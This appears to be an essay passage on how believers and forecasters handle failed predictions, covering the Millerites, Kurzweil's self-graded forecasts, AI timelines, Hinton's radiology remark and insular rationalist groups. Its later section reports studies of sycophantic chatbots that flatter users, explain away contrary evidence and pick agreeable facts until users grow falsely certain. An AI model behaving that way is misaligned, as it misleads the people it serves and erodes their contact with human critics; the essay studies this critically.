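According to the most influential reviews of this literature, groups usually survive. Melton argues that times of testing tend to strengthen religious groups. In *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, Dawson (1999) agrees more cautiously that many groups survive. He warns against relying on Martin's group, because it contained so many researchers, and thinks Festinger made too much of recruiting.

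Melton's best example is the Millerites. William Miller predicted Christ's return for 1843 and then for two dates in 1844. When the last date passed, Miller admitted his error, but most of his estimated 50,000 followers would not. Some set further dates, and fewer people accepted each one. Hiram Edson had waited with other believers in his barn in Port Gibson, New York, until midnight. He came to think that the date was right, but that Christ had entered the inner room of the heavenly temple that day instead of coming to earth. The Seventh-day Adventists grew from those who agreed with him, and Melton counts several million Millerites today.

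*Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2023) objects that this literature suffers from survivorship bias because it over-represents groups that lasted long enough for someone to notice them. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 groups suffer a failed prophecy and only 20 survive. Scholars later hear of 18 survivors, which still have members and newsletters, but only 8 of the 80 groups that dissolved. The survival rate among the 26 known cases would be 69%, when the true rate is 20%.

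Kelly also rechecked the reviewers' cases. He says that of the five groups Melton offered as survivors, two fell apart at once, one lost a great many members, and nobody can verify what became of another. Dawson listed a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, as a survivor although, according to his source, it no longer existed. Both reviewers counted Martin's group as a survivor. Kelly concludes that even in the published cases, which ought to over-represent survivors, the most common outcome was that the group ended.

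This seriously weakens the older view, but a count of groups that dissolved can't show that failed prophecies are "fatal", because small religious groups end for many reasons. Kelly himself quotes the historian Greg Eghigian, who found that local flying-saucer clubs of the period often lasted only a few months, even without a failed prophecy. To measure the effect of a failed prophecy, a researcher would have to compare groups that set a date with similar groups that never did.

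Kelly also found that groups that base their predictions on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better after a failure than groups that depend on a leader's private revelations. This helps to explain why the examples point in different directions. Edson could reject Miller's reading of the Bible and still believe the Bible, whereas Martin's followers had no source for the flood except Martin. A failed prophecy does less damage when the group's other beliefs don't depend on it. Melton had made a related point against Festinger, that millennial groups are rarely organised around a single prediction.

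### Ways of absorbing a failure

Melton's most quoted claim is that "within religious groups, prophecy seldom fails". He means that believers rarely describe a prophecy as having failed. In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott, then 64, announced that she would bear a holy child called Shiloh, and several doctors agreed that she was pregnant. No child came. Her symptoms disappeared, and she died within weeks. A follower, George Turner, explained that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven. Turner then announced that the child would return in 1820. When the child did not appear, Turner lost his following to John Wroe, who taught that the wait would be of indefinite length.

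Zygmunt proposed three responses to failure: correct the date, blame some interfering force, or claim that the prophecy came true at least in part. Melton thinks groups usually choose the third, typically by saying that the event happened on an invisible, spiritual level. Balch and colleagues counted seven explanations in Missoula alone. The table combines these lists.

| Response | Example | Could later events count against it? |
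|---|---|---|
| Set a new date | Turner's return of Shiloh in 1820 | Yes, when the date passes |
| Say the event happened invisibly | Edson's account of the heavenly temple | No |
| Match the prophecy to another event | Chase added a "season" of three months to a missed date and arrived at the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center | Hardly, since some event will nearly always fit |
| Blame interference | A hostile force delayed the timetable | Only if the group says how to detect the force |
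| Announce a reprieve | Martin's message that the group's light had saved the world | No |
| Call it a test of faith | Jensen's description of 1980 as "God's fire drill" | No |
| Deny that anyone predicted it | The shelter group reread its prophecies and found no forecast of an imminent attack | Only if someone wrote down beforehand what the group expected |

Setting a new date is the only one of these responses that openly risks another failure, which may be why it seldom works for long. The other explanations need not be dishonest, and one of them could even be true, but believers rarely allow for them before the prophecy fails. If Martin's followers thought that enough light could persuade God to cancel the flood, they should have included that possibility in their forecast before 21 December. Someone who gave a reprieve a 40% chance could not have given the flood more than 60%. Someone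 who was 95% sure of the flood on the 20th had left at most a 5% chance of a reprieve, so they could not explain the dry streets by a reprieve on the 21st and claim to have predicted it.

Some scholars think the denial is often right. In *How Prophecy Succeeds* (2010), Chryssides argues that neither biblical scholars nor the Watch Tower Society, which directs the Jehovah's Witnesses, share Festinger's idea of prophecy as a prediction liable to fail. In the Book of Jonah, for example, Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days, the people repent, and God spares the city. The prophecy was meant as a warning and it succeeded, so anyone who judges it by whether Nineveh fell has misunderstood its purpose.

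This protects some prophets better than others. Chryssides himself traces four periods in the Watch Tower Society's calculations about the last days, including a revised chronology in 1935. A group that calculates a year is making a claim about that year, whatever else the prophecy is meant to do. Jensen and Chase distinguished between prophecy, which came from God, and their own predictions, which were fallible human research. The distinction is reasonable, and Jensen had always drawn it, but it became much more prominent in the 1990s, after the dates began to fail. It would have been more useful in 1980, as a reason to tell people how likely the research was to be wrong.

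### From groups to individual credences

Almost none of this research measured how confident believers were. Observers counted converts, defections and press releases, which can change differently from private belief. According to *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009), scholars have even reduced the test of Festinger's theory to whether believers proselytize. A member can stop recruiting out of embarrassment while still firmly believing the prophecy, or keep attending for her friends' sake after she has stopped believing it.

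A group's average confidence can also rise after a failed prophecy, even if every member becomes less confident, because the doubters leave. Suppose five believers have a credence of 0.9 and five have a credence of 0.5, for an average of 0.7. After a prophecy fails, their credences fall to 0.8 and 0.3, and the five doubters leave. The average among those who remain is now 0.8, and a visitor would report that the failure had strengthened the group's faith. Yudkowsky described this process in "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", and the forum post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* notes that he relied on Festinger's book. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the book, but given Kelly's findings, it needs a better example. Even Festinger and his co-authors described several people walking out as the saucers repeatedly failed to arrive, but a year later Festinger wrote that the group's conviction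 had not seemed to waver.

Leaders' real beliefs are the hardest to judge, because leaders have the most to lose by admitting an error. Christianity Today describes the case of Jeremiah Johnson, a preacher who prophesied that Donald Trump would win the 2020 election. After Trump lost, Johnson said God had told him he was wrong, and he apologised publicly. He closed his ministry and lost hundreds of major donors, while some of his followers were still urging him to make more political prophecies. His case shows that a person who claims to speak for God can accept that a prophecy was wrong. It also gives other prophets a reason to hide their doubts, so Chase's boast about his record is weak evidence of what he really believed.

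The clearest evidence of how strongly an individual believed comes from one of the last members in Missoula who still cared about the dates. He told the researchers that he felt stupid whenever one failed, and that he would leave if the nuclear war had not come by 2000. He was probably far too confident that the war would come, but he had said in advance what would change his mind, which Mitchell's partisan refused to do.

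## Technology predictions that outlived their deadlines

Ray Kurzweil, who eventually said yes when a reporter asked whether AI was his religion, has published grades for his own predictions, which few prophets do. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded the 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He counted 115 as correct and 12 more as "essentially correct", which makes 86%. He called another 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He credits his success to his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that the power and price of information technology improve exponentially, and so smoothly that wars and recessions hardly affect them.

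The 86% figure is still in use. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, put it in the title of a newsletter advertising a 2026 event, Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*. Kurzweil told the podcast network TWiT that 86% of the predictions "were correct within one year". In his own report, he used a looser standard. He counted predictions that he thought would come true in the next year or two, and he defended his forecast that a supercomputer would reach 20 petaflops (20 million billion operations per second) by 2009 as only a few years off. IBM was planning to start one up in 2012.

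IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), by the science journalist John Rennie, reports that Kurzweil's first count was higher still, at 102 correct or essentially correct predictions out of 108. By October Kurzweil had found another 39 predictions in the same book. Both the total and the percentage correct depend on how a reader divides the sentences into separate predictions.

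### What other graders found

Kurzweil complained, fairly, that critics picked out his failures. One had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and left out the rest. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to avoid such selective counting in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). He first picked ten predictions at random and judged five more or less true, four more or less false and one impossible to classify. Then he asked volunteers to rate 172 statements about 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine did this for him directly, and a second group did it separately through Youtopia, a volunteering website.

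In 2020, 34 volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019 in the same way, giving 3,078 verdicts. About 12% of the verdicts were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and half or slightly more "false". The raters all agreed on only five statements, which they rated false. His forecasts about virtual reality did especially badly.

| Grader | Year forecast | Statements | True or nearly | Partly true or undecided | False or nearly |
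|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, second count | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

The blogger Dan Luu gave Kurzweil the lowest grade, 7%. Luu graded a list of predictions on Wikipedia that Diamandis had cited to support the 86% figure, so the two percentages cover different sets of predictions.

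The volunteers weren't ideal judges either. They knew whose predictions they were grading, and a reader of Armstrong's results pointed out that people tend not to know about the newest products, which would lead them to mark true statements false. The same reader thought Kurzweil made the opposite mistake, believing new technologies were more widespread than they were.

### How loose words raise a score

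Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He graded this correct, partly because people carried music players in their shirt pockets and could buy a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He called this essentially correct after including the printer on a person's desk and noting that a single device might soon have eight processor cores, each of which he counted as a computer. He stood by his forecast that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, although Rennie found a market survey that projected their share of the non-memory semiconductor market at only about 6% even by 2015.

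Each of these readings has some merit. But Kurzweil chose them after he knew what 2009 looked like, and he nearly always chose the one that helped him. If he had defined "common" before looking at the evidence, he would sometimes have had to mark his own predictions wrong.

How strictly a grader treats compound predictions matters as much. Armstrong picked ten of Kurzweil's predictions at random and found about half of them more or less true. One reader graded the same ten and gave Kurzweil between 10% and 20%. The reader required every part of a prediction to hold, while Armstrong gave credit when most of it did. Grading each part separately creates a different problem. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The first claim was false and the second true, so he gets 50% even though the only surprising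 claim was wrong.

Kurzweil gave no probabilities, so calculating a Brier score for him requires assuming some. Suppose he had given every statement 95%. If 86% came true, as he says, he would score about 0.13, which would make him look like a good forecaster who was slightly overconfident. If 48% came true, as Armstrong's nine volunteers found when undecided verdicts are excluded, he would score about 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50% every time.

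### What Kurzweil got right

Comparing Kurzweil to a coin flip is unfair in one respect, because he came up with the statements himself. Most specific claims about the world ten years from now are false, so being right 30% or 40% of the time is well above chance. Armstrong called him an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". A high score can also mean that someone took few risks. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mostly for conservative predictions and for betting against other people's bad ones.

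Some of Kurzweil's correct predictions were less original than they look. His admirers often mention that in 1990 he predicted ordinary people would use networked computers to get information. Rennie replies that the French were already doing this. Their government had been handing out free terminals since 1981, and by 1987 almost three million were in use.

Kurzweil's forecasts about software have held up better than those about hardware and biology. He had expected carbon nanotubes to begin replacing silicon in computer chips by 2019, but another reader of Armstrong's results noted in 2020 that they had not. Speech recognition, machine translation in conversation and the wide use of neural networks had all arrived, some only in the previous few years, though few people in 1999 would have predicted the success of neural networks.

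The most important of the software forecasts is still open. Kurzweil has long said that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a judge talks with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In 2002, he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor put up $20,000 for a bet on it. According to TWiT, experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 thought human-level AI was a century away, and in 2010 IEEE Spectrum reported that neuroscientists and AI researchers found Kurzweil's timetable highly unrealistic. His timetable no longer looks extreme, because most forecasters have been expecting too little of AI, as Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

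This complicates any simple use of a track record. Some of the people who studied his 2019 forecasts suggested that he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. On that theory, what he forecast in 1999 for 2029 should arrive after 60 years instead of 30, in 2059. A reader who corrected all his dates this way would have treated AI like nanotubes, although his record on software was already better. (The theory is also hard to test by waiting. Most of the forecasts are about technologies that, once they exist, go on existing, so his score will rise with time even if he had no insight into dates.)

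Kurzweil has also described how he would judge a near miss in the bet. He made a film in which an AI fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil wrote that Kapor would then win the money, but that his own vision of the future would be "essentially correct". He is partly right. Suppose the chance that a machine would first pass between 2030 and 2033 was 15% under his view of AI and 0.5% under the view that AI is centuries away. A pass in 2033 would then be 30 times as likely under his view as under the other. It would still refute his claim that a machine would pass by 2029, which people might have planned around. He could have accounted honestly for both points by giving a probability for each date, but he hasn't said how late the machine would have to be for him to be wrong.

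Kurzweil has at least refused to move his 2029 date for artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2024) wrote that Kurzweil seemed to be pushing back the forecast, Kurzweil emailed to say that he had neither revised nor redefined it, and that he still meant AI that could do any cognitive task an educated human can. But he told TWiT that AGI means matching an expert in every field at once, which is a much higher bar. A machine could meet the first definition by 2029 without meeting the second.

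### A longer life, always later

Kurzweil's forecasts about ageing matter more here than those about keyboards, because they promise an escape from death. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. He meant remaining life expectancy, so people who lived to see this would, on average, gain time faster than they used it up. By 2016, according to Luu, he expected unbounded life expectancy by 2029, so the predicted wait had grown from ten years to thirteen.

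Part of the problem was his claim that life expectancy was already growing by almost half a year per year. Luu puts the real figure at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide growth came from poorer countries catching up as fewer people died early, which is little evidence of how long anyone can live. To reach a full year per year, the rate would have to double from 0.5 but grow fivefold from 0.2, and Luu finds that growth since 1950 has mostly been steady or slowing.

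Missing a date is no disgrace. Luu's more serious charge is that Kurzweil keeps setting new dates by the same method, extrapolating ever faster growth, without asking why the old ones were wrong. This may have been easier because nobody made him ask. Dorothy Martin's followers sat up together waiting for a flying saucer, but no one gathered to check the life expectancy figures when Kurzweil's 2011 deadline passed.

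### Twenty years away since 1950

Since the 1950s, people have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 of these predictions from a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter assembled at the Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, and he and Sotala used those years to test two old jokes about the field.

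Forecasters don't generally predict that AI will arrive just before they die, in time to save them, contrary to a joke known as the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The pattern would have been strong evidence for the incompatibility view, because it would have meant that people were basing their dates on hope.

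The other joke is that AI is always about twenty years away, and it has some truth to it. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern, so in this respect the newer forecasts resembled the failed ones. That is weaker evidence against the newer forecasts than it sounds, because if human-level AI ever arrives, any prediction of "in twenty years" made twenty years earlier will have been right. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) treats the similarity between old and new forecasts as a weak sign that forecasters were not responding much to evidence, which seems about right.

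Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and amateurs predicted much the same dates. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, regardless of who made it, and Kurzweil and at least four other people appeared in both groups. Both researchers acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong sent new figures. AGI researchers put AGI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. AI Impacts had already suggested that such gaps could arise because optimists about a technology are more likely to become experts in it.

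### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said on stage in Toronto that "People should stop training radiologists now". According to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), he also called it "just completely obvious" that AI would outperform humans in the field within five years. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, remembers that Hinton was extraordinarily confident and that the two leading AI researchers beside him did not object. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that, nearly a decade later, radiologists were earning an average of $571,000 a year and demand for them was growing fast.

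When a reporter asked Hinton in 2025 about his failed prediction on radiologists, he said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Stempniak, in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, reports that Hinton thought he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Kurzweil could have said the same of his twelve near misses. At a Berlin trade fair that year, Hinton again predicted that AI would be able to replace radiologists "in about five years", according to heise online's *Geoffrey Hinton*, but this time he said the doctors would be doing other things.

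He went further in June 2026, calling it "a bad prediction" in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said he had misjudged demand. A radiologist's time is a large part of the cost of a scan, so when AI helps radiologists work faster, scans get cheaper and hospitals do more of them. He had also misjudged the job, because he based his idea of it on a former student who didn't much like people and had taken a post where he only read scans. Most radiologists also do other things, such as discussing treatment with people.

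Hinton still thinks that AI will end up reading nearly all scans and that he was "way early". He remembered making the original remark in a hospital lecture, which doesn't match what Gans saw, although he may have had another talk in mind. Even so, he had found specific errors in his reasoning and applied what he learned to call centres. He said people will want many more scans if scans are cheap, but they won't want many more calls about their bills, so AI will replace call-centre workers. The interviewer disagreed. Asked whether there would be fewer radiologists, Hinton said he didn't know for sure.

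This error was fairly easy for Hinton to admit because neither his reputation nor anyone's hope of salvation depends on radiology. He would face a harder test if his warnings about AI as a threat to humanity began to look mistaken.

### Telling a revision from a rescue

One way to test a generous reading of a prediction is to check whether it was already true when the prediction was made. In February 2005 Kurzweil told a conference that "By 2010 computers will disappear", because they would be so small and so well hidden in clothes and surroundings. As Rennie points out, smartphones and pocket computers were on sale before 2005, and some of the audience probably had them in their pockets. Kurzweil was therefore wrong unless devices like smartphones and tablets count as computers disappearing, in which case it had already happened when he spoke and he had predicted very little.

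A forecaster who revises honestly gives others the same leeway he gives himself. If Kurzweil's machine can arrive four years late and still count as a success, then a sceptic who said "not before 2033" should also count as right if it arrives in 2029. Kurzweil has never given his critics that leeway. In his report, he counts his own near misses as successes and treats his opponents as if they had all said "in centuries" or "never".

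An explanation for a missed prediction should also change something else the person believes. Hinton's explanation about demand, for example, changed what he expected for other jobs. Saying only that the prediction was early changes nothing but the date, and a person can say it after every missed deadline. Someone who has learned only that things take longer than he thought should at least make his next forecast later or less confident. Hinton's forecast of "about five years" in Berlin was neither later nor less confident.

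Refusing to revise a forecast can be reasonable, however. Kurzweil kept his 2029 date for human-level AI through years of ridicule, and since 2022 the evidence has moved in his favour. An observer could not have told from his stubbornness alone whether he was ignoring evidence or reading it better than his critics. He based his lifespan forecasts on the same law of accelerating returns, and the evidence went against them.

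It helps a great deal if other people can grade the predictions again. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks set dates for his own predictions, and he grades them in public as those dates arrive. He labelled each one "by" a certain date, "no earlier than" a certain date, or not in his lifetime, which he defined as not before 2050. Brooks grades himself, as Kurzweil does, but he has left himself less room to decide afterwards what a date meant. Grace found the error about experts because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data.

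People who admit errors can have the admission used against them. When a clip of Hinton's admission spread in September 2026, an opinion piece in Townhall (2026) used it to argue against regulating AI, reasoning that if he could be so wrong about a neighbouring field, politicians had no grounds for confidence. By contrast, Diamandis had used Kurzweil's 86% figure in Metatrends to advertise an afternoon with Kurzweil at MIT in May 2026.

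## How committed groups treat critics

Strangers could grade Kurzweil's predictions because he published them. Members of a close-knit group hear most criticism of their shared beliefs from each other, if they hear any, and what they tell each other depends on how the group treats people who speak up.

### Reassurance, limits and penalties

Tetlock and Oppenheimer (2008), in *The boundaries of the thinkable*, apply the model behind the laboratory studies of outrage to political movements. They argue that people who share a cause look to one another for reassurance that their values rest on something firmer than social convention. A member who asks why a value is so special undermines that reassurance, and the others tend to decide that she is stupid or ill-intentioned. They may snub her at a party or expel her from a coalition. They also expect everyone else to join in, so even a bystander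 who partly agrees with her has a reason to keep quiet.

These penalties make the reassurance very weak evidence. Suppose that in an open group, 80% of the members who doubt a forecast say so. A member who agrees with the forecast is then five times as likely to stay silent as one who doubts it. In a group that punishes doubt, perhaps only 5% of doubters speak up, and the ratio falls to about 1.05. A newcomer who sees twenty members of the second group stay silent learns very little about what they think.

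A group can become more certain of its views without punishing anyone. *Extremism and Social Learning* describes people as "Credulous Bayesians" who give too much weight to other people's opinions when those opinions come from the same sources. Suppose five friends read the same essay, which is twice as probable if the singularity is near as if it is not. A woman who thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the singularity is near should move to 0.33 when they tell her about the essay. If she treats their five opinions as five independent pieces of evidence, she will move to 0.89.

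Doubters may also leave, even when no prophecy has failed, and their departure raises the average confidence of those who stay. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky recalls a transhumanist mailing list on which a few social democrats insulted the libertarians until most of them left. The list then moved well to the left. He advises groups to wait before ejecting anyone, because once the oddest member has gone, somebody else becomes the oddest. A person who disagrees with everything can be useful, since milder critics look reasonable by comparison.

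### Groups that closed themselves off

The rationalist community formed around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking, and many of its members expect AI to cause human extinction unless someone makes a heroic effort to prevent it. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups in the community with very strange beliefs, even though rationalists prize calibration and so ought to be good at hearing criticism. Some of these groups did no obvious harm, but the best known, the Zizians, has links to six violent deaths. Brennan, also a rationalist, interviewed ten people connected with the groups, and the interviewees included Brennan's exes and former clients.

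Black Lotus was a group that ran a camp at the Burning Man festival. When a follower objected to something the leader had done, the leader would ask several others what they thought. Even if three of them told him he was wrong, he would send the fourth to talk to the objector, so she never heard that most people agreed with her.

Leverage Research, an organisation that studied psychology, became isolated, though no one person planned it. The researchers lived together to save money and mostly dated and socialised with each other. Leverage provided their meals and handled their mail. Its research teams kept their work secret from one another, so the more sensible teams could not check the others. Some researchers began using "demons" as a metaphor for mental processes that pass between people, and gradually came to take the occult seriously.

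These groups are indirect evidence about sacred commitments to AI, because neither formed to worship or prevent it. Brennan thinks AI mattered because its stakes made everything else seem trivial. People who believed extinction was near, but couldn't get a job preventing it, joined any project that seemed likely to help. Some spent years in tense conversations about their own psychology, hoping to remove whatever stopped them from being useful.

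Other rationalists shared these convictions and did well. Mike Blume was depressed and unemployed when he joined Benton House, a shared home for talented young rationalists, where he learned to program and became more stable. Residents played calibration games and found jobs. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs reasoning workshops, tried new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped the techniques that didn't seem to help. Brennan concludes that groups stay healthier when they do things that can visibly fail. This is plausible, but it comes from interviews after the fact. One interviewee also suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about.

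Outsiders can make a group's isolation worse. Members of Leverage had to defend or apologise for it at parties, so they went to fewer. Brennan advises friends of someone in such a group to stay in touch and talk about ordinary things.

### When the critic is a chatbot

Someone who builds a faith around a chatbot may never meet a doubter, whereas a sect has to silence its doubters or wait for them to leave. Followers of Robotheism believe they have awakened a divine consciousness in systems such as ChatGPT by using "sacred prompts". *Social (Cult)ure*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Link, reports that their chatbots call them "spark bearers" and that the Church of Robotheism teaches that an Eternal Code underlies creation. A chatbot can produce a different revelation for each user, unlike a preacher who gives one sermon to a whole congregation.

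There is little evidence about how people with religious commitments to AI respond to criticism. *The Ten Commandments of the New AI Religion* reports that its author's criticism drew unusually vicious emails from "true believers", but believers who take criticism calmly have less reason to write, so these emails may not be typical.

The Link says that Robotheists are "actually suffering from AI psychosis", which confuses a belief with an illness, since a person can worship a machine and be well. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, prefer the term "AI delusions" because it covers more cases and names a symptom rather than a diagnosis. In psychosis, delusions occur together with hallucinations, disorganised thought and difficulty functioning. The paper quotes a psychiatric manual that defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that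 are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". That definition alone would include many political partisans, but delusions also differ in how much they distress a person and affect her behaviour.

People can also become deluded without religion. Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, by their own or their families' account. One user tried to create a church and wrote at length as a prophet, but about half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. When users raised contrary evidence, the replies sometimes explained it away. The researchers chose only logs that showed signs of delusion, so the study cannot show how common such cases are or whether flattery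 caused them.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who applies Bayes' theorem perfectly but wrongly assumes that her chatbot is impartial. She starts with a credence of 0.5. In each round she says which way she leans, and the chatbot replies with one piece of evidence that favours one side with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If she receives twelve more pieces for the false answer than for the true one, she becomes over 99% sure of the false answer. When the chatbot always chose the reply that best supported what she had just said, half of the simulated users became that sure of the false answer within 100 rounds.

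Limiting the chatbot to true statements and warning users about flattery each made this less common, but neither eliminated it. A chatbot can mislead with true statements by choosing the agreeable ones, much as the leader of Black Lotus chose the follower who agreed with him.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. Someone who guesses "going up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 will feel encouraged, although the new numbers fit both rules. Among people who received random examples, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses.

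Research on personal advice is more mixed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that agreeable replies made people surer that they were right in a conflict and less willing to repair it. But *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that people who discussed personal matters with an agreeable chatbot for three weeks became no more certain of their views than people who used a neutral one. They also spent just as much time with other people, though they enjoyed it slightly less (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). In a separate experiment, 500 people tried an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one and one that challenged them, and 54.6% preferred the agreeable one.

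After one conversation with an agreeable chatbot, people expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them. A believer who feels this way may gradually stop raising her beliefs with people who would question them. The results therefore suggest that a chatbot could weaken the influence of human critics without making anyone more certain. However, these participants were not in a sect, and each conversation started afresh.

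She can test the chatbot fairly easily. Batista and Griffiths point out that a chatbot will often agree with a user who suggests that films are getting longer, and also with one who suggests they are getting shorter. If she opens a new conversation, argues against her own belief and gets an equally warm reply, the first reply had a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it was almost no evidence for her belief.

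### Treating a machine as infallible

A machine that really knew more than any human would have a better claim to authority. Uyar (2024), in *ASI as the New God*, argues that people may come to see an artificial superintelligence as infallible, like a god, and stop questioning its decisions. He calls this form of government "technocratic theocracy". He points out that nobody checks a calculator's multiplication, even if the calculator cost a dollar. He imagines an AI that has prevented a dozen wars and then names 100 people to kill for the good of future generations. This kind of trust has older precedents. The New York Times' *Could AI be the next Jesus?* compares chatbots to the oracle at Delphi, a woman people believed to be in direct contact with Apollo.

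Uyar offers an argument but no evidence that people will behave this way. Trusting a reliable machine can also be good calibration. Suppose an AI is right on 99% of yes-or-no medical questions and a doctor is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right 11 times out of 12, so the doctor should usually defer to it. But a hospital will find the cases where the AI was wrong only if somebody records the disagreements and checks them later. People who think the AI is infallible have no reason to keep that record.

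A good record is also evidence of reliability only on similar questions. People trust calculators because anyone can check the answers. An AI's success in medicine, or even in preventing wars, would be much weaker evidence that it could judge whether 100 people ought to die, and no later observation could straightforwardly show that its answer was right.

### Rabbis, prizes and pollution permits

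Religious traditions have also had to decide how far to defer to a superior mind. In a story in the Talmud, Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his colleagues about whether an oven is ritually pure, and a voice from heaven says that he is right. Rabbi Joshua replies that the law "is not in heaven", and the majority keeps to its ruling. The Mishnah, the legal code on which the Talmud comments, also records minority opinions, partly so that a later court can rely on them. For about four centuries the Catholic Church appointed an official to argue against proposed saints. These institutions show that people can organise disagreement about things they hold sacred, although they did not deal with forecasts and their tolerance had limits, since the rabbis went on to ostracise Eliezer.

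Some people with strong convictions about AI pay for criticism. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI, offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its thinking. A top prize went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon. The prizes show that the foundation wanted to hear objections, but not that anyone there changed their estimates as a result. Grace's correction of Armstrong and Sotala is better evidence that criticism can change minds, because all three belonged to the small community of researchers worried about AI, and both men accepted that they had been wrong.

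Members also criticise their own movement in public. After the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had funded much of effective altruism, the pseudonymous freedomandutility (2022) posted *EA is probably undergoing "Evaporative Cooling" right now* on the movement's own forum. The post warned that the least committed members were probably leaving and that those who remained might be worse at noticing mistakes. Other members voted it up, though it gave no count of who had left.

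Tetlock and Oppenheimer's own cases, published in Dædalus' *on nature* (2008), mostly show taboos weakening. They looked at four moral lines drawn by American environmentalists, and only the ban on oil drilling in an Arctic wildlife refuge held almost completely. Many groups had disliked letting companies trade permits to pollute. The Environmental Defense Fund annoyed its allies by supporting permit trading, but they kept working with the group. After trading had cut acid rain cheaply in the 1990s, some groups that had opposed it or stayed neutral claimed part of the credit.

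The two authors suggest that varied funding helped because donors could move their money and no one could enforce a single position. They also think people deny trade-offs most easily when they are in opposition and do not have to make policy. If so, an AI movement with many funders and some responsibility for results should take criticism better than a household of believers with one patron. They call their account largely anecdotal, and it relies on the experience of Oppenheimer, who advised the group that comes out best.

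### Signs that a group can be corrected

An outsider can check several things without knowing whether the group's beliefs about AI are true.

| What to look for | Why it matters | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Members can say what would change their minds | They have accepted that the belief could be wrong | They may name something that could never happen |
| Known dissenters keep their positions and friends | Other members' agreement then means something | The group may keep one harmless critic for show |
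| Members have homes, incomes and friends outside the group | They can afford to disagree or leave | Independent people can still defer to a leader |
| Some of the group's work can visibly fail | Members get used to finding out that they were wrong | Success at programming does not test a belief about the singularity |
| Criticism has led to a dated change in a forecast or policy | The group has acted on an objection | The change may be trivial |

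The first comes from Tetlock and Oppenheimer, who ask whether people would change their minds if the facts were different. They treat a flat "no" and deep annoyance at the question as the sign of a real taboo. The next three draw largely on Brennan's advice to people who worry about joining a bad group. The last is probably the hardest to fake, but a new group may not have had time to change anything.

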